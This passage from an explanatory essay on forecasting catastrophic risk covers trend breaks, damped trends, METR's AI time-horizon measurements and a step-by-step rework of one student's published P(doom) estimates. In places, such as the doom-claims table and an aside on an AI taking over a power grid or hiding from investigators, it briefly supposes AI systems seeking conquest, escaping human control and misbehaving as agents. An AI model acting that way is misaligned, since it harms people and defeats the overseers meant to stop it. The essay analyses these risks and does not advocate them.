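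That 6% should average over breaks that raise the risk and breaks that lower it. If half would raise it to 11.5% and half would lower it to 0.5%, the average is 6%. Someone who considers only the breaks that raise the risk will use 11.5% instead and get an overall estimate of 8.5%. When the trend itself is the danger, as it was for von Foerster, the risk is higher if the trend holds. With a risk of 20% if it holds and 5% if it breaks, the overall estimate is 9.3%, less than half the 20% that extrapolation alone would give.

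The 6% also has to cover all 25 years, including those before the break. If the chance of a break is 4.8% a year, a break within the period comes after ten or eleven years on average, which leaves only fourteen or fifteen years under the new conditions. If the person reached 6% by imagining 25 full years under those conditions, the right figure is nearer 4%, and the combined estimate drops to about 3%.

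Using a single value for *q* is a shortcut, since two breaks in 60 years are compatible with many rates. Averaging over those rates, as Laplace did, gives a 35% chance that the pattern lasts and an estimate of 4.2%. The difference from 4.55% is too small to matter with inputs this rough.

A person can't use the old pattern to estimate the risk if that pattern breaks, so they have to use their own reasoning for that case. Suppose they put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if the pattern breaks and accept 1% if it holds. With about a 71% chance of a break, their overall estimate is 21.6%. A record with two breaks is therefore a reason to come down from 30% to about 22%, rather than to the 1% they would reach by extending the trend.

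This method would have failed on the population curve in 1960. The 24 estimates showed no obvious break in 1,958 years, so the method would have given the curve a 97% chance of lasting until 2026. A person therefore has to check first whether the pattern can physically continue to the end date. If it can't, the chance that it lasts is zero whatever the record shows. It also helps to check how often the series was measured, because two dozen estimates spread over nineteen centuries could easily miss breaks that lasted for generations.

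### Damped trends and growing errors

Forecasters of sales and other business series have long had a less drastic way of distrusting a trend. They extend it, but by less each year. If a series now stands at *L* and has been rising by *B* a year, the *damped* forecast for *h* years ahead is

$$L + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,B,$$

where φ is a number slightly below 1. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie published this method in 1985. The statistician Spyros Makridakis has run competitions since 1982 in which forecasting methods predict large collections of real series, and damped trends have done well in them, usually better than trends extended in a straight line.

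Damping is close to the break-rate method. If a trend has a chance of 1 − φ each year of stopping completely, its average extension after *h* years is exactly the sum in the formula. A yearly chance of 4.8% makes φ equal to 0.952, and 25 years of such a trend produce about as much growth as 14 years of the undamped one. The competitions' forecasts mostly ran from a few months to six years ahead, so they can't be used to choose φ for the year 2100. But a slight damping that hardly matters over six years removes almost half of the growth over 25.

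For technology there is better evidence about longer forecasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies whose costs tend to fall exponentially. In their model the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. If the shocks are unrelated and have a typical size *s*, and a forecaster estimates the steady amount from *m* years of data, the typical error of a forecast *h* years ahead is

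$$s\sqrt{h + \frac{h^2}{m}}.$$

The *h* under the root comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The *h*²/*m* comes from the forecaster's error about the steady amount, which affects every future year in the same direction and so accounts for most of the error in long forecasts. With five years of data, the typical error at 25 years is eleven times the error at one year. Farmer and Lafond used a version with correlated shocks and tested it by *hindcasting*, which means forecasting from earlier dates using only the data available then. The errors for many technologies and horizons followed the same distribution, so one can use the formula for a technology that was not in their sample.

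Suppose that over ten years of data, the cost of making a dangerous virus has fallen by an average of 18% a year, with yearly shocks of similar size. The central forecast is that in 25 years the cost will be about 1/148 of today's. The typical error is a factor of 6.5 in each direction, so it could well be 1/23 or 1/960. If the virus becomes a serious threat once the cost has fallen a thousandfold, the central forecast is that this will take more than 34 years. But there is still a 15% chance that it happens within 25 years, assuming that errors follow a bell curve. A forecaster who allowed for future shocks but treated the average rate of decline as known would have put the chance at 3%.

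Basing the forecast on a different cause doesn't help much. Wright's law ties the fall in cost to the amount produced, while the generalised form of Moore's law ties it to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that in the vast majority of cases the two laws' errors have the same sign and a similar size. Someone who gets the same answer from both therefore learns little more than they would from one.

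### Whether war has declined

People sometimes disagree about whether a trend exists. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of many kinds has declined, and that the absence of war between great powers since 1945 is part of the decline. He credits stronger states, trade and changing moral attitudes, among other causes. If he is right, someone estimating the chance of a nuclear catastrophe should use a lower rate of war than two world wars in thirty years.

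Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb replied in 2016 with a study of conflicts over the last 2,000 years. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so the average over any ordinary stretch of years will usually miss them and be too low. They also found no trend in the intervals between the largest wars. Aaron Clauset (2018) modeled the wars between states from 1823 to 2003, assuming that nothing about the causes of war ever changes. His models often produced quiet periods like the one since 1945, and violent ones like the thirty years before it. By his calculation, the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a change.

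The peace is still some evidence of a decline. Suppose that wars on the scale of the world wars either still occur at the twentieth-century average of two per century or now occur at a quarter of that rate. The chance of 81 years without one is 20% at the old rate and 67% at the lower rate, a Bayes factor of 3.4 in favour of a decline. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be 77% confident in the lower one. They should still give such a war a 41% chance by 2100, because they give a 23% probability to the old rate, at which the chance is 77%. On this evidence Pinker is more likely right than wrong, but it would be a mistake to plan on the assumption that he is right.

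Even a third world war might not kill more than 10% of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe here. The Second World War killed about 3% over six years. Whether another would pass 10% depends on the weapons used, and we can learn little about that from the record since 1945. On Clauset's fitted curve, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare, but applying the curve to a war larger than any on record is another extrapolation.

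### How long a task an AI system can complete

For AI, people most often extend a trend that METR measures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the system's success to the time people needed, and finds the time at which success is 50%. A horizon of five hours therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works.

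METR (2026) gives a doubling time for horizons of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and of 89 days since 2024 on a newer and larger set of tasks. These rates amount to 3.3-fold and 17-fold growth a year. If both are right, the trend broke upwards around 2024.

Part of the difference comes from the measurement. METR warns that the trend is sensitive to the mix of tasks, and that it didn't re-estimate the models from before 2023 on the new set of tasks. The change of tasks alone shortened the fitted doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. But the speed-up also appeared on the old tasks. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

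The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rose with length, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models were in that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which may have made the trend look faster in those years. It can't explain the fast growth since then, when horizons were longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 89 days per doubling, that shift equals less than four months of growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't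 test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to decide what to do about a possible break. In January 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that growth had sped up, so she raised her median to 24. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, and she called her forecast much too conservative. She had noticed the break but given it very little weight. The faster trend, with its 89-day doubling time, would have implied about 115 hours by December, and an even split between the two trends, on a logarithmic scale, about 47. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6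 was shaky, though, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The tasks then became too short to measure the models' abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the rest were estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research were still improving quickly but getting harder to measure. So nobody can say with much confidence whether the 89-day pace has continued.

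We also can't yet rule out a curve that levels off. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of a levelling curve looks exponential too, so tiny differences in the data would give very different ceilings. The break-rate method gives a rough answer where curve-fitting can't. If we count one break in seven years, the yearly chance of another is 2/9, and the present pace has a 37% chance of lasting four more years.

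*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, reports that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's benchmark give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, and the critique argues that the gap is widening. If the gap were constant, it would matter less than it seems, because a factor of 33 is five doublings, which take about 15 months at the 89-day pace. But if it is widening, the benchmark trend is faster than the trend in useful work.

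The rate of progress depends heavily on how reliable the system has to be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's kind of curve to those four percentages, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to over two hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, a rate that would double it in a year and a half. This calculation is crude, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, but it suggests that the critique is right about reliable work and that progress has been much faster on work that may fail half the time. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

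Lewis (2026) argues, more basically, in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree on a thermometer always means the same change in temperature. Without such a unit, one can't say that AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. If he is right, a break on the chart may come from the choice of scale, and a person should look for it on several measures before counting it.

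### From capability to catastrophe

Even with a perfect forecast of AI horizons, a person estimating the probability of catastrophe would still need to know the level of capability at which the danger becomes serious, and the chance of catastrophe once AI reaches that level. Similarly, a population forecast was not enough to predict how many people would starve.

Suppose the person thinks the danger starts when AI can do tasks that take a month of working time, about 167 hours. That is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours in February 2026. The trend reaches it in January 2027 if the doubling time is 89 days, and in spring 2028 if it is seven months. The difference between those dates has almost no direct effect on an estimate of catastrophe by 2100. The pace matters mainly because it changes how long people have to prepare, and so the chance that things go badly.

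The expert panel's 2026 medians put a rough limit on this effect. If the METR chart persuades someone to raise their chance of rapid progress from 20% to 50%, their probability of catastrophe under those medians rises only from 3.6% to 6%. No capability chart could raise it above 10%, the panel's median if progress is rapid, because any further increase depends on what AI systems would do with their abilities and whether people could stop them.

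METR's tasks are also a narrow sample of the abilities that matter. METR notes that the tasks are self-contained, that a computer can score most of them, and that AI systems do worse on messier work. Taking over a power grid or hiding from investigators would be very messy. Anyone who links the horizon to a dangerous ability should therefore treat the link as another uncertain estimate, with its own range.

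### Every long trend has some break in it

Any long series contains a break if one looks closely enough, so a break should lower trust in a trend only if its cause could recur. In the fourteenth century, plague reversed the growth of Europe's population. Antibiotics now treat plague, so it is unlikely to cause a second break, but a new disease without a treatment could. The person making the estimate should therefore count this break, and describe its cause broadly enough to cover the forms in which it could return, as "an epidemic nobody can treat" rather than "plague".

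The long peace is a harder case. Europe had avoided a general war for 99 years before 1914, and that peace ended through rivalry between great powers bound by alliances. Such rivalries and alliances still exist, so 1914 should be included when counting how often the trend has broken. Nuclear weapons, which did not exist then, make leaders more afraid of starting a war, and that is a reason to expect longer intervals between breaks. They also make catastrophe much more likely if the peace does break, so the two effects on the final estimate partly cancel.

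If one of the two breaks in the 60-year example had a cause that can't recur, leaving it out of the count raises the trend's chance of lasting 25 years from 29% to 44% and lowers the combined risk from 4.55% to 3.8%. Even if both breaks are left out, the chance of another shouldn't fall to zero, because the next break may have a new cause. For example, nothing in the population record before 1960 resembled the fall in births that followed. Laplace's rule allows for new causes by giving a 1.6% yearly chance of a break even after 60 years without one.

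The cause of the latest speed-up in AI is disputed, and it affects whether the next break is more likely to be a slowdown or another speed-up. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. If they are right, a slowdown has an obvious cause, because spending can't outgrow the economy forever. At Anthropic, a capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The same critique reports METR's judgement that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of that acceleration by October 2026. That would be a feedback loop like the one von Foerster saw in population, and while it lasted, the next break could well be another speed-up.

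## Combining both adjustments: a published case reworked

Few people publish every step between their initial estimate and their adjusted one. Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, has done so twice on the Effective Altruism Forum, both times for his "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ruins humanity's future. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), he started at 30.63%, then applied one discount because past predictions of doom had failed and two because well-placed people seemed unworried. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), he started at 42.22% and adjusted only for the opinion of superforecasters. His adjusted estimate rose more than sixfold in fourteen months, and he attributes most of the rise to a change of method.

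### How he reached the initial estimates

Robins worked from a list by Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and estimates the probability of doom at about 50%. The list contains eleven claims that someone who doesn't expect doom might believe. Robins merged two of them, set aside one about whether such predictions make sense at all, and gave each of the rest a probability.

| Claim | 12 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | August 2026 |
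|---|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Humans would spot and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| People can align a superintelligence | 20% | 20% | 20% |
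| Once they have, we will enjoy peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| An unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Initial estimate** | **30.63%** | **37.5%** | **42.22%** |

His totals fit the following calculation, shown here for 2026. AI well beyond human intelligence arrives by 2040 with a probability of 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. To destroy humanity, it then has to be dangerous, lack moral goodness, want to conquer, stay unaligned despite people's efforts, escape being stopped, and spare nobody:

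$$0.9405\times 0.99\times 0.85\times 0.75\times 0.80\times 0.70\times 0.99 = 32.9\%.$$

In another 46.6% of cases the AI is harmless, well-meaning or under control. Robins gives even these cases a 20% chance of ending badly, for instance under a permanent dictatorship. This adds 9.3 percentage points and brings the total to 42.2%.

The 2026 post gives the previous year's figures as about 37.5% and 3.38%, not 30.63% and 2.76%, because Robins had revised the first post eleven days after publishing it. He explained the change to Shapira in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a podcast debate from July 2025. After reading a paper by Anthropic on misbehaviour by AI agents, he had cut the chance that AI would share human interests by default from 40% to 15%. That halved his probability that AI wouldn't try to conquer the universe, which was enough to raise the 30.63% to 37.5% with the rest of the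 calculation unchanged.

### Multiplying the wrong quantity

In 2025 Robins thought these initial estimates much too high. He multiplied by 0.75 because humanity had survived every earlier prediction of doom, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought doom very unlikely, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials, who should be well informed, weren't behaving as if they expected it. Together these factors multiply to 0.09, which reduces 30.63% to 2.76%.

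He called them Bayes factors, but Bayes factors multiply odds. A probability of 30.63% is odds of 0.442. Multiplying by 0.09 gives 0.0397, which is a probability of 3.8%. The revised estimate of 37.5% should have become 5.1%, not 3.38%. These corrections are small next to everything else that is uncertain in the estimate, but the mistake grows with the number one starts from:

| Initial estimate | Probability × 0.09 | Odds × 0.09 |
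|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45% | 0.47% |
| 30.63% | 2.76% | 3.8% |
| 60% | 5.4% | 11.9% |
| 90% | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| 99% | 8.9% | 89.9% |

Under the first method, nobody's estimate can end above 9%, even if they are certain of doom. A commenter called Jason noticed this the day after the post appeared and said that the result came largely from the factors rather than the eleven claims. In the debate, Shapira stated the correct rule, that such a factor multiplies the odds, but neither Shapira nor Robins redid the calculation. During the conversation, Robins loosened his factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 and said his estimate had moved from 3% to 8%. Applied to the odds, the new factors would have given 11.9%.

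Even on the right scale, a fixed factor is a poor way to represent a group's opinion. Suppose Robins had started at 0.12%, the figure he attributed to the superforecasters. The factor of 0.2 would still have lowered his estimate to 0.024%, even though he already agreed with them. Under the modesty argument, people should move towards others' estimates, so the size and direction of the change must depend on both starting estimates. From 30.63%, the factor of 0.2 gives the same result as averaging log-odds with a weight of 27% on the 0.12%. That is close to the weight that people in advice experiments typically give a stranger, although Robins wrote that he assumed he was the one in error.

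### The 2026 revision

By 2026 Robins had concluded that a Bayes factor couldn't do this job, and he took a weighted average instead. He reported the superforecasters' median from a survey in May and June 2026 as a 0.88% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, and gave it a weight of 60%:

$$0.6\times 0.88\% + 0.4\times 42.22\% = 17.42\%.$$

This moves the estimate towards the group's, as it should. But 16.9 of the 17.4 percentage points come from his own estimate, so the answer would still have been 16.9% if the superforecasters had said one in a million. In effect, he has multiplied his estimate by 0.4. The result is also capped again, though at a higher level than before, since someone certain of doom would end at 40.5%.

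Averaging log-odds with the same weight gives 4.9%. Robins mentions that he could have adjusted "logarithmically" and that the 60% is largely arbitrary, but he doesn't show how much either choice changes the estimate.

| Weight on the superforecasters' 0.88% | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29.8% | 16.3% |
| 60% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 9.1% | 2.1% |

The highest figure in the table is fourteen times the lowest, although all the figures use the same two estimates, Robins's own and the superforecasters'. His 17.42% is the right answer if he thinks there is a 40% chance that his picture of AI is correct and a 60% chance that the superforecasters' is. But he describes the weight as a measure of how far he trusts their judgement compared with his own, and for that purpose averaging log-odds is the better default.

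Robins also wished for an established rule for choosing the weight. The formula for minimising expected error is one, though its inputs still require judgement. If his errors are unrelated to those of the superforecasters' median, giving his own estimate 40% of the weight implies, under this formula, that his typical error is only about a fifth larger than the median's. That is a confident belief for one person to hold about himself relative to a group of proven forecasters, even on a question where their record may not count for much. If he thought his typical error was twice as large as the median's, the formula would give the superforecasters 80% of the weight.

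Most of the change between the two years disappears once the arithmetic is consistent. His 2025 estimate becomes 5.1% when the three factors are applied to the odds, and his 2026 estimate becomes 4.9% with log-odds averaging. The two agree partly by accident, since he dropped some evidence and reweighted the rest. But if he had applied the 2026 formula and the 0.88% to the previous year's 37.5%, he would have got 15.5%. His changed views on the eleven claims therefore account for only about two of the fourteen points between 3.38% and 17.42%.

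### Whether the two numbers describe the same event

Robins compares his 42% with the superforecasters' 0.88% as though both were probabilities of the same event by 2050. His list requires AGI by 2040 but sets no date for the disaster that follows, which could come in 2045 or 2080. The superforecasters' figure for 2100, which he gives as 2.4%, may therefore be the fairer comparison. Using it raises the log-odds average from 4.9% to 8.7%.

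The survey and Robins's estimate also cover different events. The survey asked about AI causing the death of more than a tenth of humanity, which includes disasters from which the survivors recover but excludes a tyranny in which nobody dies. Robins says that "doom" can mean extinction alone or can include a lasting dictatorship, and that people should specify which they mean, but he doesn't do so for his own number. The 9.3 percentage points that come from harmless or obedient AI seem to belong mostly to the wider meaning. Without them, his estimate is 32.9%, which covers roughly the same event as the survey if a hostile AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

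A third mismatch is harder to repair, because the 2026 survey asked for estimates under both slow and rapid progress in AI, and Robins quotes the superforecasters' figures without saying whether they assume either. He is 95% sure of AGI by 2040. The experts' median for 2050 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. If the 0.88% assumed slow progress, and the superforecasters' answers rose in the same proportion, about 4.4% would fit his view better, and using it would make his log-odds average 12%.

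The comparison in the 2025 post was worse. Its 0.12% came from the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, whom the organisers had chosen for their low estimates, and it covered the period to 2100, while his own figure stopped at 2040. Commenters pointed out most of this within days. Peter Wildeford, who had taken part in the project, warned that people routinely misread it. He put doom at 20% to 30% but extinction below 5%, because his definition of doom included a future in which humans live well but have lost power. Another commenter, Jeroen Willems, had assumed that everyone meant extinction. Two people who expect the same outcomes can therefore give values of P(doom) that differ by a factor of five because they define doom differently.

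### The two factors he dropped

Robins gives two reasons for dropping the discount for failed prophecies. One is that most past prophets were cranks and zealots, so their failures have little bearing on warnings by leading scientists. This is a fair reason to reduce the discount, but not to drop it. The other is that nobody could have survived to record an extinction, a point Shapira had already made in the debate. But most of the failed prophecies on Robins's own list, such as Malthusian famine and worldwide totalitarianism, would have left plenty of witnesses, so their failure still supports a discount.

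Restoring the 0.75 factor makes little difference. Multiplying the odds by it lowers his estimate from 42.22% to 35.4%, and the log-odds average with the superforecasters from 4.9% to 4.4%.

His reasons for dropping the discount for calm developers and officials are better. In 2025 he argued that these people weren't suicidal and would stop if they expected to die. He now thinks they could stay quiet or carry on for other reasons: some may think the benefits are worth the risk, some may want to stop but fear that a rival won't, and officials may worry about looking foolish. Their silence is evidence of safety only if it is more likely when AI is safe. Suppose they would keep quiet in 90% of safe worlds and 54% of dangerous ones. The factor for their silence is then 0.6, as he first assumed. If competition and embarrassment raise the 54% to 85%, the factor is 0.94, which makes little difference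 to the estimate.

They weren't all silent even then. One commenter on the 2025 post quoted Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as calling the underlying risk "pretty high". Another commenter, who worked in government, told Robins he was vastly overrating what senior officials know.

Robins adds that insiders have since begun to speak up, and cites a July 2026 statement in which over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help pace the technology. If that is right, dropping the factor isn't quite consistent, because if silence is evidence of safety, speaking out must be evidence of danger. On the first set of numbers, insiders speak out in 10% of safe worlds and 46% of dangerous ones, so their speaking out multiplies the odds of doom by 4.6. On the second set, it multiplies them by 1.5. Ignoring both silence and speaking out is consistent only for someone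 who thinks insiders are equally likely to speak out in safe and dangerous worlds.

A separate factor would still be the wrong adjustment, because superforecasters read the same public warnings and can allow for them. It makes more sense to pool the opinions of informed insiders, as a second group, with the superforecasters' from the start. Robins notes that AI experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters in the 2026 survey, but gives the experts no weight.

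### Counting the past twice

The 2025 method also double-counts the historical record, a fault that correct arithmetic wouldn't have fixed. Robins applied one discount because catastrophe had never happened and another because superforecasters thought it unlikely. But forecasters who give a low probability of catastrophe have usually allowed for the historical record already, as the sceptics behind his 0.12% had.

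The size of the error depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the arguments about AI alone would lead any sensible person to a probability of 20%, and the historical record has a Bayes factor of 0.1. Forecasters who have considered both estimate 2.4%. Someone who has considered only the arguments estimates 20% and wants to adjust for the record and the forecasters, giving the forecasters equal weight in log-odds.

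- If they apply the record to their own estimate first, they reach 2.4%, the same as the forecasters, and pooling leaves them there.
- If they pool first and then apply the record, they go from 20% to 7.3% and then to 0.8%.
- If they pool and leave the record out, they stay at 7.3%.

The first answer is right, since it uses each piece of evidence once. In general, let $x$ be the person's own log-odds, $g$ the group's, $t$ the logarithm of the trend's Bayes factor, and $w$ the weight the person keeps. Adjusting first and then pooling gives

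$$w(x+t) + (1-w)\,g,$$

while pooling first and then adjusting gives

$$wx + (1-w)\,g + t.$$

If the group has already allowed for the whole trend, the second formula over-adjusts by $(1-w)\,t$, and leaving the trend out under-adjusts by $wt$. A person should therefore adjust their own estimate for trends before pooling it. If they can't tell how much of the trend their intuition already includes, or don't trust their reading of the record, they should pool and skip the trend. Skipping it produces a smaller error than applying it last whenever the group has more than half of the weight, as the superforecasters did for Robins.

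All this assumes that the group used the historical record, and the best way to find out is to read its members' written reasons. A virologist who gives 5% after studying a particular laboratory may not have considered how often pandemics happen. In that case, applying the trend after pooling doesn't count the same evidence twice.

Recent surprises can also be counted more than once. Rapid progress in AI led Robins to raise his probability of AGI by 2040. He then gave the superforecasters less weight, partly because they had failed to foresee that progress. But he also reports that their estimates of AI risk had risen since earlier waves of the survey, so they had probably already accounted for some of that progress. Lowering their weight as well makes sense only if he thinks the bias that caused the old mistake still affects their new answers. In that case, it would be cleaner to correct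 their estimate for the bias and then choose the weight on other grounds.

### The estimate done in order

Robins's own inputs are enough to redo the calculation for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. His initial estimate is 32.9%, which is too low by less than two percentage points because his list treats AGI after 2040 as harmless. Multiplying the odds by 0.75, the factor he once used for failed prophecies, lowers this to 26.9%. Pooling that in log-odds with the superforecasters' 2.4%, which he gives a weight of 60%, produces 6.8%.

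That figure is only as good as the choices behind it, so the next step is to change them one at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8% |
| Start from his full 42.22% | 7.8% |
| Skip the trend | 7.5% |
| Use a trend factor of 0.5 | 5.8% |
| Use the superforecasters' figure for 2050 | 3.8% |
| Double the superforecasters' odds, for underestimating AI | 9.9% |
| Give the superforecasters a weight of 30% | 14.0% |
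| Give the superforecasters a weight of 80% | 4.1% |
| Average probabilities instead of log-odds | 12.2% |

The result here depends mostly on the weight and the formula, which are the choices Robins defended least, and barely on the initial estimate and the trend. Someone in his position could honestly report "about 7%, and anywhere from 4% to 14% on other reasonable choices". If every choice shifts the result in the same direction, it can be as low as 1.7% or as high as 31%. Two decimal places, as in 17.42%, suggest a precision that nobody has. In the debate, Robins gave a range from about one in a thousand to 80% or 90%.

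### Whether the factors were chosen to fit

Before he wrote the 2025 post, Robins already believed the probability was between 1% and 5%, and 2.76% falls in the middle of that range. He acknowledged that this was a red flag and promised he hadn't aimed for it. Jason suspected Robins would have picked different factors if the eleven claims had led to a different estimate. When Shapira asked Robins for his gut feeling, he said 3%, and explained that he had been intuitively taking the three considerations into account all along.

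That may be true, but then the agreement between his intuition and his calculation can't confirm either, because both contain the same judgements. In his favour, when his initial estimate went up to 37.5%, he left the factors alone and let the answer rise. This was a weak test, though, since 3.38% was still within the range he had expected.

A harder test is to apply the same factors to a very different starting point. Had the eleven claims given 5%, his factors would have taken him to about 0.5%, below anything he found believable. If he would then have chosen milder factors, his choice depended on the conclusion. It's safer to write the factors down before computing the initial estimate. It also helps to look for considerations that would raise the estimate, because all three of his lowered it. Shapira offered one, that the Earth has had several mass extinctions. The example was weak, but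 he was right that it's easy to add corrections in whichever direction one likes.

### What one may expect to believe later

The last check concerns future changes to the estimate. In an essay from the time of GPT-4, Joe Carlsmith, who has written on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, points out that a coherent person can't expect their estimate to rise on average, because if they did, they would already have reason to raise it.

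This limits how likely a large rise can be. Suppose someone at 10% thinks there is a chance $q$ that they will one day reach 50%, and imagine that they stop revising at the moment they do. Their later estimates have to average 10%. The cases where they reach 50% contribute $0.5q$ to that average and the other cases contribute at least zero, so

$$0.5\,q \le 0.1,$$

and $q$ is at most one in five. In the same way, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. For someone at one in a million, the chance of ever reaching even 1% has to be below one in 10,000. The rule applies equally to people who are nearly sure of doom. At 99.99%, they should give less than a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

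The *direction* of the next change can still be predictable. Carlsmith describes a passenger on a river boat who faces an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile on, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. The passenger will probably see no sign and raise the estimate to 10%, but there is a 20% chance of seeing one and lowering it to zero, so the expected estimate stays at 8%. Someone who expects AGI but thinks it will probably go well is in a similar position, and may well become slightly more worried as it approaches.

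Carlsmith found that his own estimate failed this check. He had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of just under 8% once such systems existed. He then imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science and strategy, and realised that he would be far more frightened than that figure warranted. He concluded that 5% had been too low. He accepts that fear at close range is sometimes a poor guide, as it is for a nervous passenger on a plane, but he tends to trust his future self, who will have seen much more of the evidence.

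In Robins's case, the check counts somewhat against the lower answers. He is 95% sure of AGI by 2040, so its arrival would barely surprise him. If he adopted 4.9% today and treated the risk as zero without AGI, he would have to expect his estimate to be about 5.2% on the day AGI arrived. If he thinks he would actually estimate 20% that day, he should estimate about 19% now or explain why 20% would be an overreaction.

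The same goes for opinions he expects other people to form. He reports that the superforecasters' estimates had risen since earlier waves. If he expects them to keep rising on average, and expects his own estimate to follow theirs, he should use the figure he expects them to reach.

His jump from 3.38% to 17.42% doesn't break the rule, because a coherent person whose estimate was 3.38% could have given up to a 19% chance of it ever reaching 17.42%. Most of the change came from discovering a mistake in the method, and the rule doesn't forbid changing an estimate for that reason. Carlsmith says it is better to admit such a mistake than to defend an old number for the sake of consistency.
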